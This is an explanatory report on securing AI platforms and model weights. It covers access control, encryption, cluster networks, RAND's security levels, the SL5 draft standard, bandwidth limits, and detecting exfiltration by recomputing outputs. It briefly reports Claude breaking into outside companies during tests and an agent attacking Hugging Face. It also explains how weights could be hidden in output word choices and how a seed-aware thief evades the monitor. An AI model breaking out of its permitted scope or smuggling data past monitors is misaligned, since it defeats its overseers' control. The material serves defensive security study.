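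Prosecutors accuse an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to use the conference room. The room had no camera when the device was placed there. OpenAI then installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed the engineer checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI dismissed the engineer and reported no sign of improper access to, or theft of, weights, source code or customer data by the engineer.

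A former OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and the trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors say the engineer was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged the engineer with espionage. They do not explain in the complaint what the recordings were for.

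The weakness was physical, whoever planted the device. Encryption and network monitoring protect files, but not a plan that someone explains aloud. Regular searches, a camera and a lock that admits only authorised staff would have made the room much harder to bug. OpenAI did find the device within days, which suggests that at least one of its precautions worked.

### How common are breaches?

Individual cases can't show how often AI platforms are breached, and the best-known survey, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, covers only organisations that had a data breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organisations breached between March 2024 and February 2025 for the report. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% did not know whether they had had one. Among those with an AI breach, 97% lacked proper access controls for their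 AI.

The 13% is therefore a share of organisations that had breaches, and the risk for an average organisation may be much lower. It represents only about 78 organisations, so the 97% is based on a small group that assessed their own controls after an incident.

How strongly the 97% figure links missing access controls to breaches depends on how many organisations without an AI breach also lack them. If half of them do, the odds of a breach are about 32 times higher without the controls. If nine in ten do, the odds are only about 3.6 times higher, and if 97% do, the survey shows no link at all. Access controls are still a sensible precaution, and the Microsoft and DeepSeek cases are better evidence for them because they show exactly how a missing control exposed the data.

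IBM, Wiz, Cathedral and Hacktron all sell security products, and a security company gains most from publishing dramatic discoveries about well-known names. The public record therefore probably contains too many of these discoveries and too few routine failures at places like small hospitals. The findings can still be true, and Microsoft and Anthropic confirmed the main facts of the cases that concern them.

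### Thefts that nobody reports

Many of these cases are public because researchers wanted to publish them. Thieves want to keep their breaches secret, and victims may too. Companies usually have to notify a regulator when personal data leak, but they often don't have to disclose the loss of a research plan or a trade secret.

Some companies don't know they have been breached. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three outside companies during Anthropic's own tests, and two of them had not noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). Three companies are far too few to estimate how often breaches go unnoticed, but they are unusual evidence because the party responsible for the intrusions disclosed them.

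Hugging Face could describe the attack on it in detail because it recovered the agent's own logs from an outside service where the agent had been running code. Few victims will get an attacker's logs, so most have to rely on their own. If those are incomplete, a company may report no sign of theft even though data was stolen.

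## Which ordinary security controls carry over, and where do they fall short?

Intruders got into most of the AI companies described above through ordinary weaknesses, so ordinary controls deserve attention before AI-specific ones. Most ordinary controls work on an AI platform without changes. They fall short mainly in large training clusters, where data moves too fast to check and stopping a machine may interrupt weeks of work, and in systems where programs log in instead of people.

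Supercomputers give a rough idea of how many ordinary controls carry over to AI platforms. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) adapts the moderate baseline of SP 800-53 for supercomputers. It adds guidance or comments to 60 of the 288 controls, and the other 228 (79%) apply as they stand. The final edition, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), also adapts 60. Some of the 60 only get an explanation, so they shouldn't all be counted as controls that fail.

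Two analyses look directly for security gaps in AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson start from the work on supercomputers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, assesses in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) how well widely used standards such as SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 fit a data centre where a single company trains its own frontier models.

Guo and Tomlinson agree with the Foundation that no established standard covers AI data centres yet, and that a new one should build on existing standards. Both want separate protection for model weights, regard the small management computers inside servers as a serious danger, and expect the speed of AI clusters to strain monitoring. But the Foundation recommends starting from the high baseline, while the supercomputer overlay uses the moderate one. The Foundation also worries about spies who pick up the signals that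 equipment gives off, which Guo and Tomlinson don't discuss. Both analyses rest on expert judgement, and neither tests how well a control works.

NIST's draft is voluntary for private companies. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, ended up in federal contracts, and that this one may too.

### Identity: people, programs and agents

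Multi-factor login requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a hardware key or a code from a phone. Some hardware keys also resist phishing because they respond only to the genuine website. According to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), multi-factor login can block over 99% of identity-based attacks.

The 99% figure is so high largely because most of these attacks only guess passwords, and with multi-factor login a correct guess alone doesn't open the account. Password guessing makes up more than 97% of the attacks, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well multi-factor login stops the rarer attacker who steals an open session or a program's key.

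Role-based access assigns rights to job roles rather than to named people. In NIST's overlay, ordinary users can reach only the computing nodes the scheduler has assigned them. They get files through a storage service but can't log in to the storage servers, and only administrators can enter the management zone. Administrators need a second, ordinary account for everyday work. A hospital could apply the same idea by letting engineers install a model but not read charts, and letting doctors query charts but not change the model.

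Login checks are looser inside the cluster. The overlay requires multi-factor login to enter, but it lets the same identity move between machines without logging in again. It notes that operators often set the time limit for logging in again "to infinity", because a long job would hang if it had to wait for a password. An intruder who takes over such a session may keep it for as long as the job runs. The management zone keeps the normal time limits.

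Programs need identities too, usually service accounts, but they can't approve a login on a phone. Help Net Security reports that many organisations leave these accounts without multi-factor protection. RAND recommends keeping their keys in a key manager, a secure store that provides them on request. The platform can also issue credentials that expire after minutes and cover a single task, unlike Microsoft's storage token, which was valid until 2051. A stolen short-lived credential soon stops working, but an intruder who still controls the program can request a new one.

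AI agents make this harder because they choose their own steps. Guo and Tomlinson count them among insiders. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. A fixed identity makes it easier to notice when an agent's behaviour changes, while a temporary one is less useful if stolen. A platform could combine them by giving each agent a permanent identity and granting it permissions one task at a time.

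Someone also has to be accountable for what an agent does. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes NIST's plan to make each action traceable to the agent and then to the person who delegated the task. NIST wants to adapt existing login standards such as OAuth, which lets people grant a program limited access without giving it their password. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, and the questions about agent identity and authorization are still open. Resolving them would not stop an agent with a genuine identity from following malicious instructions hidden in a document.

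### Encryption and its keys

Encrypting a disk is easy, but the platform then has to keep the key somewhere. The usual solution is envelope encryption, which uses two layers of keys. To store a patient's file or a set of weights, the platform's software goes through four steps:

1. It creates a random data key and encrypts the file with it.
2. It sends the data key to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds a master key and never releases it.
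3. The module encrypts the data key with the master key, which engineers call wrapping, and returns the result.
4. The software stores the wrapped key next to the encrypted file and erases the plain data key.

To read the file, a service logs in to the module and sends it the wrapped key. The module checks the service's permissions, unwraps the key and returns it. The service then decrypts the file in its own memory.

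Someone who steals the disk gets an encrypted file and a wrapped key, and can't read either. Changing the master key also takes little work. At Hokkaido, for example, the hospital would only have to rewrap a data key of perhaps 32 bytes, without re-encrypting the 595 gigabytes of weight files.

Encryption keys must be kept separate from the data they protect. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes server firmware that encrypted its users' passwords but stored the keys beside them. NVIDIA's security researchers read both through a programming interface and decrypted every password.

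Envelope encryption stops helping once an intruder controls a running service. An inference server is authorized to use the key for the weights, so the hardware security module, working as designed, will unwrap that key for an intruder who controls the server. The intruder may not even need the key, because the decrypted weights are already in memory.

Designers can still limit the damage. If each patient's file has its own data key, the intruder has to request the keys one by one. An alarm should go off if a service that normally unwraps 50 keys an hour suddenly requests 10,000, and the module can refuse requests above a limit. This works for patient files but not for weights, because the server needs them in full. Protecting weights once they are decrypted takes hardware that hides memory from the rest of the machine, or limits on what can leave the platform.

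### Networks too fast to inspect

Network separation divides a platform into segments and places firewalls between them to filter traffic. It does little against someone who is already inside or has a valid password. A zero-trust design therefore doesn't assume that internal traffic is safe, and requires every user, device and program to prove its identity and its right to make each request.

Zero trust would make it much harder for an attacker to get from a forum or a payroll tool to the inference server. But that server has to read the model's weights to do its job, so an attacker who compromises it may still be able to steal them. Guo and Tomlinson are too optimistic about this case when they write that zero trust prevents the theft of a model even if an attacker has compromised one component.

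Network controls are harder to apply inside the training cluster. Firewalls mostly monitor traffic entering or leaving a data centre, but accelerators send enormous volumes of data to one another within it. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that the points where an operator could inspect or block this traffic "simply don't exist" in accelerator networks.

These controls are missing because the machines access one another's memory directly, through remote direct memory access (RDMA). RDMA skips the operating system and all its security features (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, *RoCE BALBOA*, 2025). The usual encryption for web traffic isn't available either, because it depends on the software that RDMA skips (*The Computer System Trail*, 2026).

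*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) reports that RDMA moved 37.2 gigabits per second between two servers with 40-gigabit cards, while ordinary networking moved 21.6. When the team programmed a network switch to encrypt RDMA traffic, the best result was 1.9 gigabits per second, which is far too slow for AI clusters, whose links carry hundreds of gigabits per second. The switch had no encryption hardware, so each 16-byte block had to pass through it ten times.

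Encryption in the network card looks more promising. Heer and colleagues built an experimental card that encrypts RDMA traffic and scans it with a small machine-learning model at 100 gigabits per second. Both prototypes use a simple form of encryption that turns identical blocks of data into identical ciphertext, so patterns remain visible. Some commercial cards also encrypt in hardware, but Bångsbo and colleagues consider them costly and warn that they tie buyers to one vendor. NIST's overlay says that encrypting internal traffic may not be practical yet and suggests private networks that outsiders can't reach.

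Standard tools can inspect the traffic on some of these networks. *The Life of a Token* (2026) distinguishes InfiniBand, a dedicated network for such clusters, from a version of RDMA that runs over Ethernet and wraps its data in ordinary internet packets. The main obstacle to inspecting those packets is their volume. The overlay suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic at the cluster's entrance so that the original flows at full speed, but the operator can then detect an attack only after the data has passed.

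InfiniBand has its own protections. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* describes keys that control which machines can communicate and others that control which parts of memory a machine may read or write. The network hardware enforces these keys, so according to NVIDIA, which sells the equipment, even an intruder with full control of a server can't override them. The keys don't encrypt data. Heer and colleagues cite research showing that similar memory keys on the Ethernet version are easy to defeat.

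For now, operators can isolate a training cluster as a single unit, with a few well-guarded access points. Hospitals like Bonn's, which run a model on one server, largely avoid the problem.

### The computer inside the server

Most data-centre servers contain a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller, which works even when the server is switched off. Administrators use it to restart the server, install firmware (the basic software built into hardware) and change how the server starts. These controllers use a management network separate from the one that carries the platform's traffic.

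An intruder on a controller operates below the operating system and everything that protects it. NVIDIA's researchers examined controller firmware that many manufacturers use, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for nine. One let an attacker run code without logging in. From the controller, the team took over the server's operating system without its passwords and disabled the check meant to let only approved software start. NVIDIA worked with the firmware's maker, American Megatrends, on fixes.

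This was a laboratory test, but real attackers use the same route. Cybersecurity News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in these controllers, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

The Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to treat the management network as "Tier-0", meaning the systems whose loss would endanger all the others. The network would be isolated, with no internet connection and a separate, guarded access point for administrators. NVIDIA also recommends prompt firmware updates and alarms for unexpected changes to settings. These measures cost little compared with an accelerator cluster, and a hospital with one server needs them too.

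### Logs as evidence and as a liability

Conventional logs show which account opened which record and when, but on an AI platform that often isn't enough. Someone using a model's answers to copy it sends requests that each look legitimate, and only their content and pattern reveal the purpose. Guo and Tomlinson therefore call logging the queries together with the responses "a key initial step" in detecting abuse.

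A complete prompt log at a hospital is a second archive of patient data, often in plainer language than the original records. Details that make the log more useful to investigators also make it more valuable to thieves. Such an archive can be left exposed, as DeepSeek's database was.

Software can reduce the risk by replacing names and record numbers with codes before it writes the log. If the same patient always gets the same code, an investigator can see, without learning who the patients are, that one account asked about 4,000 of them in a night. But a rare diagnosis and a date may still identify someone. This redaction can also destroy the evidence a hospital needs to warn patients whose details were stolen. To preserve that evidence, the hospital could keep the table matching codes to patients under a separate key that only a few investigators can use.

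Retention raises a similar conflict. Bonn deletes chats after 30 days, while RAND recommends keeping camera footage and door logs for 90. If someone extracts data slowly over three months, a 30-day limit erases most of the text before anyone notices. The platform can analyse each conversation before deleting it and keep only the results, such as the number of patients mentioned or a warning score, for longer. This preserves signs of only those kinds of abuse that someone thought to look for.

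Envelope encryption helps with deletion. If the platform uses a separate master key for each day's conversations, the security module can destroy each key after 30 days. The text then becomes unreadable, even in backups that nobody can alter.

Large clusters also produce more log entries than operators can easily store, partly because thousands of machines record the same event. NIST's overlay ranks the management zone first for detailed logging and the access zone second, with storage and computing last. NIST also warns against cutting back on records of administrators' actions. The ranking suits AI platforms fairly well, since prompts arrive through the access zone, but it gives little priority to the storage servers that hold the weights. AI operators should make an exception for these servers and log every checkpoint read.

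### Patching during a training run

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw too, so users need to install the fix before attackers exploit it. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack has fallen "by more than 1,000" since 2018. They give no unit, so the figure is evidence only that the time has shortened. They also expect AI to help attackers develop exploits faster.

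Operators of training clusters have reasons to delay installing fixes. According to NIST's overlay, some jobs run longer than an organisation's own deadline for installing a fix. A new driver may also change the results of calculations or fail to work with other software. A test system of the same size is often impractical, according to the overlay, so some faults will appear only on the real cluster.

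Stopping a training run to install a security patch need not delay it much, because operators already save checkpoints in case hardware fails. If they stop just after saving one, they lose only the time it takes to patch and restart. Two hours would be less than 0.3% of a 30-day run, and a two-hour stop every week would take up about 1%. Operators can sometimes avoid a full stop by patching a few machines at a time, unless the flaw is in something the whole cluster shares, such as the storage system.

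Inference is easier to patch. A large service runs many copies of a model and can update them one after another while the rest answer requests. A hospital with a single server has to accept a short outage.

Operators can't fix every flaw at once, so they should start with the machines that outsiders can reach and with the management network. Computing nodes can wait longer if they really are isolated. Finding flaws takes less work than the size of a cluster suggests, because many nodes are identical and the overlay allows operators to scan one on behalf of the rest. The overlay describes regular checks of entire file systems as infeasible, but operators can still check the much smaller set of files that contain the model and the system software.

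The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the cost of lost computing time also complicates the decision to cut off part of a cluster when operators suspect an intrusion. It recommends written response plans for events such as the theft of model weights or tampering with a checkpoint. Such a plan should name the person who may halt a training run at night without first finding an executive who will accept the cost.

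## How can model weights be kept from being stolen, and by whom?

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and the developer can't undo the theft by patching software or changing passwords. Ordinary controls make the files harder to reach, but how much protection they need depends on the attacker, since stopping a foreign intelligence service takes very different defences from stopping a hobbyist. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the best-known attempt to match defences to attackers.

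### Five levels of attack and defence

RAND's researchers collected 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen passwords, breaking the access controls, and bypassing them, for example by finding a forgotten copy. A fifth covers attacks particular to AI, such as using a model's answers to copy it. The other four are eavesdropping on networks and equipment, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired.

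A company has to defend against all nine, because strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Even perfect encryption on the servers doesn't protect a copy that an engineer keeps on a laptop.

RAND also defined five levels of attacker by their people, time, money and existing access. It described a security level for each, SL1 to SL5, that should stop those attackers. Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it.

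| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with some expertise, several days and up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, least privilege, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, keys in a key manager, hardware login keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Few central copies, software interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
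| SL4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, hardware that hides data in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, with several years, up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, mathematical verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

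RAND puts insiders at SL3, alongside criminal gangs, because defending against either takes a similar investment. A company that stops at SL2 is therefore unprepared for theft by its own staff. RAND says SL1 to SL4 would "likely" stop the attackers they are designed for, but says only that SL5 could plausibly do so.

The number of independent layers matters because an attacker's chances of getting through each one are multiplied together. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each layer, two layers leave a 1% chance and four leave 0.01%. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent. A shared administrator credential like the one at Hugging Face could let a thief through every layer at once.

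RAND wrote its security levels for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A hospital that has fine-tuned a model on patient notes mainly needs to protect it from criminals and insiders, so SL3 would be a reasonable goal.

### How RAND made its estimates

The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies. The interviewees estimated how likely each level of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector, on a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). RAND then showed them the provisional scores, collected their objections and held workshops to debate the scores in person. Most interviewees commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore rounded summaries of opinion, not true averages.

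The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. RAND generally put each security measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it guards against. Only the two strongest levels of attacker scored above 1 on eight of the 38 attack vectors, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore those eight.

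Each score also describes a single operation. If an operation has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a state that tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top two levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

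Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is a reason to lean towards the pessimists, because anyone who counts only known cases will underestimate the danger. But outsiders can't check this testimony, so the scores for the strongest attackers deserve less confidence than the rest.

### Where developers stand

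Little public evidence shows which level the leading developers have reached. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), suggests that most frontier developers may already follow the practices of the lower levels. But in the talk *Security*, the director of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies on the highest level, mentions that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A company where this happens doesn't even meet SL2. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an outside assessment that neither the data centres nor the AI companies could stop a state from stealing weights. All of this evidence suggests that the leading developers are well short of SL5, though none of it is an audit.

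In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described an SL5 facility that a developer could build now with proven technology. It would use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and formal methods, which mathematically prove that a component does exactly what its designers specified. The trade-offs are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and wants detailed design and prototyping to begin. SL5 therefore now looks feasible for a small, specialised service, though the design still has to be proven in practice.

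### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force has published a plan for securing a whole AI company, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, is an overlay on SP 800-53 and covers only measures that take years to prepare. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but they and their employers don't necessarily endorse all of it.

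The draft assumes the strongest attacker RAND describes, which is about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is mainly meant for a company that is close to automating AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could give up those sales and cut the model off from the internet.

The company's research network would be air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It could span several sites with encrypted links between them. Each link would need two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product wouldn't expose the traffic.

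This network contains the weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the machines that have to read the weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research into the model's inner workings take place there. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

Enclave machines run only signed code. After testing a program, the company uses a secret key to compute a signature from the program's exact contents. The machine checks this signature before running the program, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Researchers can't try out new code inside an enclave, so experiments, including those that AI models design, run on confined machines elsewhere in the research network.

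Signed code can still leak data if an intruder runs approved operations in a harmful order. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip's built-in software could allow only approved sequences, or that developers could merge small operations into larger ones and verify those. They list the feasibility of both as an open question.

The draft also gives every staff position a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. It requires all staff to fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances, and the company also interviews staff at the top two levels and their references. SenL-3 staff have to report foreign contacts, SenL-4 staff have to announce their travel, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions on later jobs. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13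 months at the highest.

Even a custodian can't act alone, because two authorised people must be present at all times in areas that hold protected information, and two must approve any sensitive operation on the weights. The company can enforce the approval rule by splitting a key so that neither person can use it without the other. If one custodian in 200 were corrupt, both members of a randomly chosen pair would be corrupt about once in 40,000 cases. But spies don't choose their targets at random, and a state that can recruit one custodian may be able to recruit or threaten a second.

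The buildings would have interlocking entrance doors and no wireless devices, with windows only where safety codes require them. Shielded racks would cut the power of radio signals from machines that process the weights to one ten-billionth of its original level, so that nobody outside could reconstruct data from the signals.

Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in outside data before a model reads it, or whether long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state. Another weakness is that the company's own security chief would certify its buildings. The draft names theft or sabotage by the AI model itself as a danger, but leaves specific measures against it to later versions.

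### How long would a theft take?

The draft's last line of defence is a limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it holds even if an intruder controls every server inside and nobody has noticed. It relies on the size of the weights:

time to steal the weights = size in bits ÷ outbound rate in bits per second

One trillion weights at one byte each take up 8 × 10¹² bits. Each token of an answer takes up about 17 bits, because 17 bits can number 131,072 different tokens, roughly the vocabulary size of a modern model.

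| Outbound rate | Tokens per second it can carry | Time to steal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 590 million | 13 minutes |
| 17 Mb/s | 1 million | 5.4 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 59,000 | 93 days |
| 0.25 Mb/s | 15,000 | about a year |

A limit of 1 Mb/s could work well for internal use. It would supply almost 600 people or AI agents at once with 100 tokens a second each. The company could support more by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the final answers, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. Stealing the weights at this rate would take 93 days, which would give the security team a fair chance of noticing the intruder.

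A public service that sends out a million tokens a second needs at least 17 Mb/s, and at that rate a thief could send out the weights in 5.4 days. If the service grows tenfold, the time falls to 13 hours. A limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the legitimate traffic, so it protects a model less as the number of customers grows. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a model much larger than the outputs it has to send. They haven't yet proposed a specific limit.

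This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The favorable view fits a model that serves a few hundred researchers, and the unfavorable view fits one that serves the public.

A thief can also shorten the time by compressing the weights. The model at Hokkaido University Hospital stores about a trillion weights in 595 gigabytes, less than five bits per weight. At that size, the theft from the public service would take a little over three days. The limit also has to apply to the enclave as a whole, because a thousand servers limited to 1 Mb/s each could together send out the full trillion bytes in just over two hours.

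The limit also hinders legitimate work, because anything too big for the capped line has to travel on encrypted disks. A courier who delivers a terabyte within a day averages 93 Mb/s, which is far faster than the line but far too slow for training methods in which distant sites constantly exchange results. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may become impossible.

The bandwidth limit's most important weakness for a platform with sensitive data is that it protects only large files. An average Stanford patient chart of 465,000 tokens would pass through a 1 Mb/s line in eight seconds.

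### Checking answers by recomputing them

A public service has to send answers, but its owner can check them for hidden data. An intruder who controls an inference server could hide the weights in ordinary replies, a technique called steganography. For example, where "big" and "large" are almost equally likely to be the model's next word, the intruder could make the server send "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1, and the customer would not notice.

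Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose detecting weight theft by checking the model's outputs. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the server normally adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. If the owner fixes the seed in advance, a separate trusted server can repeat the calculation and determine which token the first server should have picked. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it because the trusted server can process all its tokens in parallel.

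Honest servers don't always match either. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The check therefore has to distinguish a thief's choices from rounding errors.

In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues limited the information a thief could hide in the traffic to less than 0.5% of it, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. For the public service in the table above, the time would increase from 5.4 days to about three years.

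The paper gives two false alarm rates, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of results. If the owner checked a million tokens a second, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms every second. A 0.01% rate would mean 100, which is still too many for people to investigate one by one.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) confirmed this problem in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. When they set the earlier method to raise an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous, it flagged at least 98% of the honest streams of answers and missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed. The test is somewhat harsh, since Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how an operator should turn ratings of single tokens into an alarm.

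The newer method adds up evidence over many answers by tracking the stake of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 and bets that the server is dishonest. Suppose honest servers produce a suspicious mismatch in at most 10% of answers. Each answer with a mismatch then multiplies the stake by up to 5.5, and each answer without one cuts it by up to half. Against an honest server, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another 1 in 200 for errors in measuring honest servers' mismatch rate keeps the chance of any false alarm within 1%, however long the monitor runs.

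This monitor caught every attack by a thief without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms in the tests. A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can limit changes to tokens where a rounding error would be plausible. The monitor caught every such attack on Qwen3-32B that hid 0.026 bits per token, but it caught none on Qwen3-30B-A3B within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. Honest mismatches are more common on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which makes the thief's changes harder to detect.

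At 0.030 bits per token, a service generating a million tokens a second would need more than eight years to leak a trillion bytes, and by then the model would be obsolete. But a 256-bit encryption key could leak in about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length used in the tests. Recomputation could therefore make bulk theft of weights impractical but, like the outbound limit, fail to stop the theft of something as small as the key to a patient database.

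The largest model in these tests had about 32 billion weights, far fewer than a trillion. The operator also has to measure the honest rate again after changing the model, the software or the mix of questions. Recomputation can't catch a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, since the trusted server would produce the same answer.

### Shuffling the weights in memory

A thief may also read the weights from the machine's memory. During inference, the weights usually stay in the accelerator's memory as one continuous block in a predictable order. Someone who records that memory, or the data being loaded into it when the server starts, could reassemble the model.

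*CloakLM* (2026) describes software that shuffles the order in which a model's layers load and the addresses where they end up, so a thief who copies the weights doesn't know how they fit together. The serving software still has to find each layer, so an intruder who controls it could probably find them too. Shuffling is therefore most useful against someone who can only record raw data, for example with a probe on the hardware. It doesn't stop weights from leaking through the model's answers.

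### Secrets small enough to say aloud

A competitor that learns how the developer trained the model may not need the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. While stolen weights give a thief one model, a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.

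Insights are much harder to guard than weights because many are tiny. A page of notes takes about 24,000 bits, which a 1 Mb/s line can send in a fortieth of a second, and an employee can remember it. The recording device found at OpenAI could have picked up such secrets.

The researchers consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors, most of which also apply to weights. Six are new: surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in conversation, former employees, and poisoned training data that makes a model leak insights. The experts worried most about people. The experts also thought even amateurs could carry out some attacks, such as those that exploit exposed passwords or careless settings. An internal coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal one team's secrets to another.

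The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the second of five insight security levels, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with their own access lists. The fourth separates the compartments with encryption, so even an administrator of one can't read another. The fifth bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments and may require staff to live on site.

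Protecting research insights hinders research more than protecting weights does, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. A company can reasonably choose different security levels, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights.

### Is SL5 worth preparing for?

One objection to SL5 is that companies can't achieve it alone. A private employer has no access to intelligence files on job applicants, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff. The US government reserves its most trusted network encryption devices for itself and its contractors. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such help is needed.

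Another objection is that SL5 would slow research too much. Engineers used to trying an idea within minutes would have to wait for testing and signing whenever the code needs direct access to the weights. A company that accepted this while its rivals didn't could lose its lead, which would make its weights less worth stealing. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong measures are necessary against states and very costly, but disagreed about whether they are worth it for a particular company.

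The task force wants companies to prepare early, without adopting all the restrictions yet, so that they can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Six months isn't enough time to construct a shielded building or vet a full staff of custodians. Chips take even longer, because their security features have to be in the design before manufacturing starts. A company that waits until it needs SL5 won't be able to get these things in time, however much it spends.

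The task force exists to promote SL5, so it isn't a neutral judge of urgency, but the point about lead times holds even for someone who doubts that SL5 will be necessary. Asking a chip maker for a security feature now is a minor burden compared with lacking it in 2029. Building shielded data centres is a much larger and riskier investment, and a company could begin with one small enclave for its most capable model, where the outbound limit works best.

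Government help is the weakest part of the plan. If adequate vetting requires government files or new legal powers, a company could have its buildings, chips and signed code ready and still be unable to reach SL5 in six months. Companies that take the 2028 date seriously therefore need to agree on vetting arrangements with the government before they start building.

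## How can a model be copied through its own interface?

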